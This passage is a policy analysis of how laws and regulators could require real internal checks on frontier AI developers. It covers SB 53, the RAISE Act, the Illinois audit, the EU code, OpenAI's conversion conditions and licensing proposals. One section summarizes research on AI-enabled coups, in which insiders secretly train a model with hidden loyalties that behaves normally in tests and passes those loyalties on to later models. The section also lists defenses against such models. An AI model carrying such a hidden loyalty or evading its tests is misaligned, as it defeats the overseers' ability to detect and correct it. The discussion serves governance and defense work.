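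In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a privacy case against Meta, then called Facebook, for $5 billion and new governance requirements. The settlement created a privacy committee of independent directors, and only a supermajority of the board could dismiss its members. Compliance officers answered to that committee, and the company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, could not remove them. An outside assessor also had to review the privacy program regularly. Meta has since merged the privacy committee into its audit committee, whose members must still meet the order's standards. Only a separate committee of independent directors may recommend adding or removing the audit committee's members.

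These terms address appointment, information and protection, and they bind even a founder who has a majority of the votes. But Meta's directors stand for election every year, so Zuckerberg can decline to reelect a committee member he could not have dismissed. In 2023 the FTC also alleged that Meta had broken the order, citing weaknesses the assessor had found in the privacy program. Meta disputed this. If the FTC was right, the order did not secure compliance by itself, but the assessor gave the regulator information it might not otherwise have had.

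### Whether Sarbanes-Oxley was worth it

Sarbanes-Oxley is the best-known case of Congress dictating how boards work, and critics have attacked it for lack of evidence. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) examined four of its mandates: independent audit committees, limits on buying other services from a company's auditor, a ban on company loans to executives, and a requirement that executives certify the accounts. No state required any of them. Romano argued that researchers had already tested several of them and found little benefit to investors, and that Congress either did not notice this work or ignored it.

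*Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the condensed version of Romano's article, reports that no study had found a link between the audit committee's independence and the company's performance, whichever measure the researchers used. Another twelve studies had looked for a link between independence and misstated accounts, and Romano did not think they justified requiring complete independence.

Romano argues that Congress legislated in a panic. The share of Americans with much confidence in big business fell from 28 percent in June 2001 to 20 percent a year later, the stock market was dropping, and an election was near. Campaigners presented reforms they had wanted for years as remedies for Enron. A serious AI accident could prompt a similar rush, which is a reason to study governance requirements before one happens.

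Nine years later, *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 papers on the Act's effects. In surveys it cited, well-informed people said the Act had improved financial reporting. The direct costs were substantial and fell hardest on small companies, but they declined over time. Congress had left the Act almost intact. According to The D&O Diary's (2014) summary of the review, many of the dire consequences critics had predicted did not happen, but it is also hard to show that the Act did more good than harm overall.

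The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Romano relied mostly on studies of companies that had chosen their own committees. A company in trouble might add independent directors to reassure investors, which would hide any benefit the directors brought. The early research on bank risk committees has the same weakness. Coates and Srinivasan could study what happened after the law took effect, but their evidence of better reporting is partly opinion, and the law covered most listed companies at about the same time, which left few similar companies for comparison. A governance requirement that covered every frontier developer at once would be just as hard to evaluate.

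Romano was asking about benefits to investors. A requirement that protected the public from an AI accident might not raise the share price, and could even lower it. So Romano's evidence does not show that such a requirement would fail, though it does show that independent directors do not guarantee success.

Romano's proposal to turn the mandates into defaults that shareholders could vote to drop fits AI developers badly. At a controlled company the founder would decide that vote, and if the competition argument is right, every developer in a close race would have a reason to opt out. Researchers at the University of Michigan thought the rules relied too much on independent directors and too little on shareholders to control executives, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Academic Study Finds Sarbanes-Oxley Reforms had Limited Effects on Corporate Governance* (2017). Relying more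 on shareholders could help at an ordinary company, but at SpaceX the chief executive is also the main shareholder.

### Telling a working check from a paper one

A regulator needs to see how a required committee behaves to tell whether it is working. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a practical starting point. They say any developer claiming to have a check should be able to identify the person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number an outsider could measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. A developer that has never used or tested its stop should say so.

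The table applies these tests to an imaginary release.

| Test | Paper check | Working check | What a regulator could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | "The safety committee reviews releases" | The chief executive signed the release, and the chief risk officer objected in writing | Interview the two separately |
| Date | The company recorded the objection after the release | The officer objected nine days before the release | Check the times on the original files |
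| Number | The committee met four times | The officer raised 30 objections, and 8 of them changed a decision | Pick several objections and trace what changed |
| Stop | The officer has a veto but has never tried it | The officer halted a release in a drill, and it stayed halted | Watch an unannounced drill |

The number of changed decisions is the most useful figure, in the authors' view, because a good objection often changes a decision before anyone has to stop anything. A count of stops is hard to interpret. If 1 release in 20 deserves to be stopped and a developer makes six releases a year, there is about a 54% chance (0.95¹²) that even a perfect officer would have no reason to stop any release in two years. The absence of a veto over that period is therefore almost no evidence of whether the officer would use one, and a drill is much more informative.

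A founder may happily obey a drill that lasts an afternoon and doesn't affect the business, so passing one may not show that the founder would obey a real stop. The regulator would also have to look for gaming, since an officer could raise trivial objections that managers quickly accept. *Who Can Say No?* offers no experiment showing that its measures work, and three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

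OpenAI's old board would have done well on these tests. The directors who made the decision were known, the date was public, and they had used their strongest power. But the decision lasted less than a week, so a regulator should also ask whether a stop held after the staff, investors and founder pushed back. Rosenbacke and colleagues raise this elsewhere, asking whether a stop would survive if competitors continued and who can fire the person responsible for it. At a controlled company, a regulator should begin with the second question, because good answers to the others may be worthless if the founder can fire that person.

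Under one proposal, developers would start by publishing their answers voluntarily, which gives competitors little useful information and slows no one down. They would then sign a contract giving an outside supervisor the power to halt certain actions, such as a very large training run. The proposal acknowledges that a contract is weakest when it matters most, because a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw from it, reorganize, or move the work abroad. It concludes that lasting oversight will need a statute.

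### When the danger is the leader

The worry so far has been that a founder will take too much risk. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a worse case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which a small group, possibly the leaders of an AI company, uses advanced AI to seize power over a country.

Someone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many other people, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI systems that could do those people's work would remove that obstacle. Leaders might openly build AI systems that obey only them. They might secretly train a model to serve them while it behaves normally in tests, and that model might pass its loyalty on to the later models it helps build. Or they might keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

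The same change would weaken governance checks inside the company. In 2023 OpenAI's staff could overrule the board because the company was worthless without them. Staff could use the same leverage against a chief executive who was planning something terrible, but only while the company still needed them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers:

- write rules that forbid their models to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and test whether the models follow them;
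- let outside experts examine models for hidden loyalties;
- secure their systems against insiders, including senior ones, who might tamper with a model or use a version without safeguards;
- tell outsiders what their models can do and how the company is using its computing power;
- give several independent groups access to the most powerful abilities, so that no small group has them alone.

They also want governments to require such measures and to hire enough technical staff to oversee them.

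A controlling founder could undo most of these measures if they were only company policy. The founder could rewrite the rules for the models, end the outside examinations, or order the head of security to grant an exception. The measures therefore depend on the same conditions as any other check. For example, the head of security would need the legal right to refuse the founder access to a model without safeguards unless a second, independent person agreed. The head of security would also need to report the request to someone the founder could not dismiss.

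Sharing access is risky because each additional group that can use a dangerous ability might misuse it or let it leak. The recommendations are also untested, since nobody has yet seized a country this way. But some of them are much less burdensome than a pause in development. Logging who uses an unreleased model and letting an outsider read the log need not delay a release, so competition is a weak reason for a developer to refuse.

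## What AI laws already require of a developer's internal governance

Governance requirements set by statute stay in force even if a controlling founder rewrites company policy. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that address the internal governance of frontier developers, and the European Union has a code of practice that does the same. The state laws mostly require a developer to describe how it governs itself and then to follow that description. The European code goes further, but none of the four texts flatly requires the committees and officers that large American banks must have.

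CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. The three state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, share most of their definitions, and their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the laws as an apparently coordinated set, in which California's provides transparency, New York's provides an oversight office and Illinois's provides an audit. In early December 2026, only California's law was in force.

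### California's duty to follow a self-written framework

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers ten subjects (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes." The law does not define those practices, so either a board committee with a veto or a single manager who reports to the chief executive would cover the subject.

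The words "comply with" give the description legal force. If a developer writes that its risk officer must approve every release, it breaks state law by releasing a model without that approval. But the developer can change or remove this rule without anyone's consent and without advance notice. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making it.

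Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large ones must regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The smallest developer covered by these duties takes in about $1.4 million a day ($500 million / 365), so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. A fine might still hurt the developer by bringing bad publicity, and fines for many violations might add up.

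The attorney general would first have to learn of a violation. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

Punishing developers for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones. Suppose one developer promises that its risk officer will approve every release, and another promises "senior review as appropriate." If both release a model without the risk officer's approval, only the first has clearly broken the law. Stelling and colleagues found that most published frameworks already used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. They add that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

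### Whistleblowers and the board

SB 53's whistleblower section contains one real governance requirement. A large developer must provide an anonymous way for employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It must tell the employee who made the report every month what it is doing about it. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. Directors therefore receive some information that the chief executive has not chosen for them, though a model may have been on sale for weeks before they receive it.

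The same section gives a risk officer some protection from dismissal. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for telling a superior, the attorney general or a federal authority about such a danger. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues.

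This protects the officer's job but does not require the company to act on the objection, so the chief executive could still release the model. The protection also applies only if the danger involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The legislature removed contractors from the protection before passing the bill, so an embedded evaluator employed by an outside organization would presumably not be covered.

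Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff, that California's general whistleblower law also protects any employee in the state who reports a suspected breach of SB 53. That could include an engineer outside risk management who knows that the company ignored its framework.

### New York's oversight office

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists the same ten subjects as California's law, including internal governance practices, but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles them. This requirement should make it easier to reject a framework that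 promises only "appropriate" review.

A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will administer the act. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. It might use these powers to make developers publish who can delay a release and who can dismiss that person, but the act does not clearly allow it to make developers give anyone the authority to delay a release.

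New York also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A developer qualifies by filing the statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The requirement is a little like a license, except that nobody judges whether the developer is fit to build the model. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

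The statement must identify a developer's owners. A privately held company lists everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, while a publicly traded one lists only those with at least 50 percent. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes but owns far less than half of its shares, so whether Meta must list him may depend on how the office interprets an ownership "interest." The company must also name three contacts, the first of whom answers official inquiries. Their duty is to be reachable, whereas the British practice is to name the executive who is accountable for a decision.

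The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The March amendment cut these amounts from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act has no whistleblower section of its own.

### The Illinois audit

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require an outside audit of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

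The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section on frameworks. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

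The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. This is the most direct test of governance in any of the state laws, because the auditor must judge whether those people have real authority as well as titles. Yet the law never separately requires a developer to designate or empower anyone. If the auditor found that the risk officer had no real authority, the developer would have to publish that finding, with any permitted redactions, but it would have broken the law only if its framework had promised to give the officer that authority.

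Publication could still help, because directors could no longer claim ignorance that the risk officer was powerless, and the attorney general would know where to investigate. Illinois has the same maximum fines as New York and adds a fine for failing to get the audit. Its whistleblower protections are like California's, including the quarterly reports to directors, but don't place California's special burden of proof on the employer.

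The Illinois audit has two weaknesses. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the law does not specify who at the company chooses. A chief executive could therefore pick the firm that judges whether the risk officer is able to challenge the chief executive. Sarbanes-Oxley, by contrast, gives this choice to independent directors.

The other weakness is timing. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models are released about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases, most of them long finished. It could reveal that a company had ignored its procedures but could rarely stop the company from doing so. This delay matters less for governance audits than for model tests, because reporting lines change more slowly than models. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as cheaper than model audits and less likely to delay a release. If they are right,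 competition should put less pressure on companies to weaken governance audits.

The audit will also need qualified auditors, a problem California took up in two bills introduced in 2025. As introduced, SB 813 concerned private bodies that would certify developers' safety practices, but it let developers decide whether to seek certification. AB 1405, as introduced, concerned the enrollment of AI auditors with the state and set rules for them, but it didn't require frontier developers to hire one. Better auditors would make an audit requirement like Illinois's more useful, but they cannot replace it.

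### Commitment 8 of the European code

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta has not signed it, so it must demonstrate compliance by other means and may face more requests for information.

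Commitment 8 of the code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a signatory to define "clear responsibilities" for systemic risk at every level of the company. The signatory must assign four jobs: overseeing how the company manages risk, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and giving the board assurance that the company's risk management works.

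The code then describes an arrangement that it presumes to be good enough, as long as it suits the risks:

- A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees risk.
- The executives who run research or products own the risks they create.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and has no responsibility for research or products.
- A chief audit executive or similar person gives the board assurance, with the support of an internal audit function or its equivalent.

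This is close to the model that American banks follow. But a developer without a risk committee hasn't automatically broken the code, since it can argue that its own arrangement allocates the four jobs clearly. The presumption encourages companies to adopt the standard arrangement, because those that do have less to explain.

The commitment also requires the company's governing bodies to make sure that people responsible for risk have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. A chief risk officer with no staff would probably not satisfy this. The company must also promote a healthy risk culture, and the code's examples include letting staff challenge decisions and not retaliating against those who report risks to the authorities.

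A separate measure in the code comes closest to creating a power to stop a release. It allows a signatory to proceed with a model only if the signatory has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If a test result makes the risk unacceptable under the company's own criteria, the company must fix the problem or hold the model back. However, the company writes the criteria and makes the determination, and the code does not prevent the chief executive from making the final decision.

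The company must explain that decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report covers why the risks are acceptable and how the company decided to proceed. The AI Office could therefore learn whether the risk officer had objected, if the company described the decision honestly.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation of a state law. But the fines are for breaching the Act, so if a signatory ignored Commitment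 8 of the Code, the Commission would still have to show that the signatory had failed in one of its legal duties.

The Commission would also need staff who can judge a developer's answers. When the code came out in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and pay far more for technical talent.

### The four texts compared

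The table separates duties to have a check from duties to describe one.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act | European code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Board oversight** | Describe governance practices; directors receive whistleblower reports | Describe governance practices in detail | Describe governance practices; directors receive whistleblower reports | Must assign oversight; a board committee is one accepted way |
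| **Named officer** | Not required | Contacts for official inquiries only | Not required, but the auditor assesses senior staff's authority | Must assign monitoring; a separate risk executive is one accepted way |
| **Internal audit** | Not required | Not required | Not required | Must assign assurance; an internal audit team is one accepted way |
| **Outside verification** | Describe any use of third parties | Describe any use of third parties in detail | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Outside tests of most new models; outside review of governance "as appropriate" |
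| **Whistleblower protection** | Required | None in the act | Required | Signatories promise not to retaliate |
| **Power to stop a release** | Not required | Not required | Not required | Company must judge the risk acceptable; nobody needs a veto |

No law in the table requires anyone other than the chief executive to have the power to stop a release. None flatly requires a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. Apart from the rules on retaliation, none prevents a controlling founder from replacing a director or officer who objects. A developer could comply with all three state laws while its founder made every important decision alone, as long as it had not promised otherwise in its framework.

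### Evidence on compliance

California's law is less than a year old, so there is little evidence on whether developers obey it. Stelling and colleagues published their ratings in December 2025, just before the law took effect, so the ratings are useful mainly as a baseline. Only Anthropic described something like an executive risk officer in detail, and it scored 75 percent on that criterion. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role, and the other eight companies scored zero.

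A developer can score low on having a risk officer or on internal audit and still comply with SB 53, which requires neither. If scores rise in a repeat assessment, the law might be the reason, but so might the European code, which encourages both. Comparing companies that signed the code with those that did not would help separate the two effects, though with only a dozen companies the result would be rough.

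The law may also enforce a different document from the one a developer is best known for. In December 2025, Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* to meet SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary policy. Two months later, it dropped its general promise to pause by revising the voluntary policy. A company can keep its more demanding promises in a document it is free to revise and put easier ones in the document the attorney general can enforce. This reduces the benefit of requiring companies to comply with what they write.

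*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's review of SB 53's first year (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), describes the law as trusting companies to choose their own safety practices while the government verifies what they claim. It calls SB 53 a "critical first step" but treats some basic choices, including how detailed the frameworks should be, as part of implementing the law. It also says California needs to strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. California has therefore made more progress in letting companies choose their practices than in verifying their claims.

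People who know the field well wrote the review, but several have since joined organizations with a stake in the outcome. One now works at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is now at OpenAI.

Starting January 1, 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports. These will be the first official figures, but they will be hard to interpret. Few whistleblower reports could mean that developers are behaving well or that their employees are afraid to report. The summaries also do not have to cover whether developers followed their own governance procedures, which the Illinois audit is supposed to check.

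According to SB 53's own text, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so high compliance would be weak evidence that the law had changed much. Better evidence would be a developer that wanted to drop a check but kept it because of the law, though companies have little reason to announce such a decision.

### The conditions on OpenAI

OpenAI is under a much stricter rule than any in the table. In 2025 its nonprofit parent wanted to turn the business it controlled into a public benefit corporation, which could raise money from investors more easily. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charities and could have gone to court to block the plan. They let the conversion proceed in October 2025 after OpenAI accepted conditions.

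The terms announced by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, concern who decides:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
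- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receive the information its directors get.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

These terms give the committee much of what it needs to refuse a chief executive. It has information, can stop a release and sits outside the company's own board. The duty to disregard shareholders also addresses the conflict of loyalty that Beltratti and Stulz suspected in bank boards.

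The committee's independence is less certain. When the restructuring took effect, all of the company's directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the foundation's board. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only foundation director not on the company's board. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to raise that number to at least two, which still allows a large overlap. A committee that answers to a board made up mostly of the company's directors may hesitate to halt the company's most important product.

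The committee also existed before the attorneys general stepped in, and OpenAI had said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns. The attorneys general's conditions turned this voluntary check into an obligation to two states. OpenAI's board could once have voted to abolish the committee, but doing so now would risk a legal dispute over the restructuring its investors rely on, which is probably a much stronger deterrent than a $1 million fine.

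None of OpenAI's rivals faces the same conditions. The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI began as a charity, and they could not use charity law to impose a similar committee on Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceX. OpenAI is therefore like a lab subject to a rule that doesn't cover its rivals. It may lose business because of the check, even if the penalty is large enough to keep the check in place.

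OpenAI was still at the frontier more than a year after accepting the conditions. This counts against the strict claim that a required check can last only if it binds every developer. But it is weak evidence that the check restrains OpenAI, because the company could have kept releasing models whether the committee found them safe or simply deferred to management.

If OpenAI kept a halt in place while a rival launched a similar model, that would be much stronger evidence against the competition argument. If it instead asked the attorneys general to loosen the terms because its rivals had no such committee, that would support the argument for binding every developer.

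## Proposals to make a license depend on governance

OpenAI accepted strict governance conditions in 2025 because two attorneys general could have gone to court to block its restructuring. A licensing requirement would give a regulator similar power over every frontier developer, and that power would last beyond any single transaction. A license is official permission to do something that is otherwise illegal. A company must keep meeting the license's conditions to retain it, and those conditions can include governance requirements.

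### Company licenses and model permits

The Federal Aviation Administration certifies American airlines as companies and separately certifies each type of aircraft they fly. AI law could also separate the two kinds of approval. A company license would allow a developer to train and release frontier models in general, while a model permit would allow it to train or release one specific model.

Governance conditions fit best in a company license, because the same risk committee and chief risk officer deal with every model. The regulator could examine them before granting the license and then supervise the company without delaying each release. A model permit requires a new decision for each model, which could create the queues that David Sacks warned of. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, so models would still need testing under a company license.

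A license strengthens a governance requirement partly because a company can lose far more by losing its license than by paying a fine. In the example of the two labs, a lab gains 4 by dropping its check. If the regulator catches one violation in ten, the fine must exceed 40 to deter the lab. A lab that drops its check while its rival keeps one earns 52. A one-in-ten chance of losing its license, and with it those earnings, for one period is an expected loss of 5.2, which exceeds the gain of 4. If the regulator caught only one violation in twenty, it would have to keep the lab out for two periods to deter it.

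These figures assume that the regulator would revoke the license whenever it found a violation. If it did so only one time in five, the expected loss would drop from 5.2 to about 1. A regulator may well hesitate when thousands of businesses rely on a company's models. A smaller penalty, such as a temporary ban on new releases, may deter more because the company believes the regulator will use it.

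A license also makes the company show that it complies before it may operate. A developer whose records are too poor to show this doesn't get the license, whereas under an ordinary rule the regulator would have to discover and prove a breach, which poor records make harder. This advantage disappears if the regulator approves everyone, and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority didn't formally reject any senior manager in the first four and a half years of its regime.

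### How the idea changed after 2023

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the license. Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) examined licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. They suggested licensing the release of frontier models and possibly their development, and doubted that voluntary certification would be enough. They also warned that licensing could stifle innovation.

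The proposed minimum standards mostly concerned models. A developer would assess a model's dangers, let outside experts examine it, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and keep monitoring it afterward. A chief executive could meet all of these standards without giving anyone else the power to object.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an AI law under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. These conditions were closer to a governance requirement because they covered how the company ran itself. But the framework did not specify who would run the programs or whether that person could refuse the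 chief executive.

Later bills put more weight on government review of models. A bill in the 2023–2024 U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee them. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This was closer to a permit for models than to the company licensing the two senators had proposed earlier.

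### Licensing the inspectors

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license the private organizations that inspect the largest developers, rather than the developers or their models. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Large developers would only have to register, as in New York, but the fine for not registering would be $10,000 a day instead of $1,000.

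Like the Illinois law, the bill would require a large developer to follow a published framework and hire an outside auditor each year.

The bill goes further by making a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, write minimum requirements for every subject in the framework. The Under Secretary could probably use this power to require a chief risk officer or an independent risk committee, but the bill mandates neither.

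The largest developers would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO). At least every six months, the IVO would assess the developer's governance, monitoring and safeguards and judge whether they make the expected benefits of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any weakness, and the IVO would have 7 days to give its opinion of the plan. The IVO would send its report directly to the Under Secretary, and the developer would send the IVO's opinion.

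However, the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to make the fix. The government could fine a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying the IVO access or misrepresenting its response to the IVO's report. Rejecting the IVO's advice is not a listed violation, although the Under Secretary's regulations might add a duty to follow it. An IVO can lose its license for poor work, but the bill doesn't license developers, so a developer can't lose a license for ignoring an IVO's good work.

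The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a model, but only if that activity posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), violating such an order could cost up to $10 million a day. The lack of a risk officer would rarely create such a risk, so the Secretary could not ordinarily use the bill's most powerful sanction to enforce a governance requirement.

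### Other proposals from 2026

Developers have written several of the competing proposals. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint, published by OpenAI on June 2, that would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law. Those state laws mostly require developers only to describe their governance, so a federal version would have the same weakness.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to publish regular risk reports and engage an independent evaluator. The Decoder reports that the plan would also let the government block risky models.

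In November, Amodei listed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Only embedded evaluators are clearly a governance check. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor, which would apply regardless of how well a company is governed.

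On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The proposal resembles a model permit in requiring this evidence first, but it does not address who makes decisions inside the lab.

Demis Hassabis favors a standards body, which could write standards for governance as well as for models. Companies could ignore those standards unless a law or a license made them binding. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, is also voluntary.

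The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes recommendations, published by California officials on November 18, that the state impose its own baseline standards on AI companies. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The governor has also signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two bills meant to improve the supply of qualified verifiers and auditors.

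On the same day, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of a power to halt a release, weak controls on the internal use of models, and too little protection for whistleblowers. None of the ten concerns whether someone inside the company can refuse its chief executive. The committee also suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. A developer might strengthen its governance to meet that duty, but it could meet it in other ways.

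The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI on November 30. Byrne (2026) writes in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* that Burnham took up many of the report's principles.

| Proposal | Does a developer need a license? | Conditions on governance | Conditions on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No, only registration | Yes: framework, audit and IVO assessment | Yes: risk assessments and emergency orders |
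| Amodei's five principles | No | Yes: embedded evaluators | Yes |
| Hassabis's standards body | Not unless a law adds one | Possible | Possible |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | No, but a lab must justify passing each limit | No | Yes |
| White House Accord | No | Voluntary outside evaluators | Voluntary |
| California's recommendations | No | Mostly shutdown procedures and outside verification | Yes |
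| *Guardrails for growth* | No | Mostly whistleblower protection | Yes |

None of these proposals clearly makes a company's permission to operate depend on having a check on its leaders, though the 2023 framework came closest.

### Embedded evaluators as a legal duty

Anthropic invited METR's staff into its offices and can ask them to leave. A statute could prevent a developer from ending such an arrangement when the findings became unwelcome.

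It could also limit the developer's control over what the government learns. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer could redact trade secrets from the public version, but officials could see the original and challenge a redaction as too broad. The report would also have to disclose any important restriction the developer placed on what the IVO could examine. Under such a rule, the government could have read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment without rival labs seeing it.

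The bill gives an IVO access to records, systems and staff on request, but does not require the IVO's people to work inside the company. Someone who is there every day may hear about an objection that managers talked an employee out of recording, which a visitor would not know to ask about.

The choice of evaluator matters as much as the access. Suppose one evaluator finds eight of a company's ten weaknesses, another finds three, and both charge the same. A developer in a close race has a reason to hire the second, and the FRONTIER Act would let it choose among licensed IVOs. According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent this "evaluator shopping."

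The bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except in cases of willful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. This would encourage organizations to take on the work, since no evaluator could pay for a disaster. But an IVO's main reason to be careful would then be the risk of losing its license.

### A sample license with four conditions

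The license below, including its numbers, is only an illustration. It covers the whole company and is based partly on the banking and nuclear rules.

| Condition | What the company must do | Evidence the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Chief risk officer** | Keep an officer who passes a fitness test, has no research or product duties, and can delay any release by 30 days. Name a deputy. Give 60 days' notice before dismissing either, and fill a vacancy within 90 days. | Contracts and pay terms; a dated log of objections and what happened to each; private interviews every quarter |
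| **Board risk committee** | Give independent directors the original test results before each release. Record the committee's reasons if it approves a release over an objection. | Minutes; original test files; interviews with the people who ran the tests |
| **Embedded evaluator** | Admit an evaluator whom the regulator assigns, with access like an employee's and the right to report to the regulator without redactions. | Access logs; the evaluator's signed list of refused requests |
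| **Changes to checks** | Assess the likely effect before cutting, merging or abolishing any of these checks, and send the assessment to the regulator 60 days in advance. | The assessment; budgets and organization charts; comments from the staff affected |

The company could suspend an officer immediately for serious misconduct, provided the deputy took over the same day. The regulator could examine the successor but could not forbid a dismissal.

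If the company breached a condition, the regulator would send a written notice. The sanctions would then become more severe:

1. After 14 days, the company pays a daily fine of 5 percent of its average daily revenue.
2. After 30 days, it may not release new frontier models. Security fixes remain legal.
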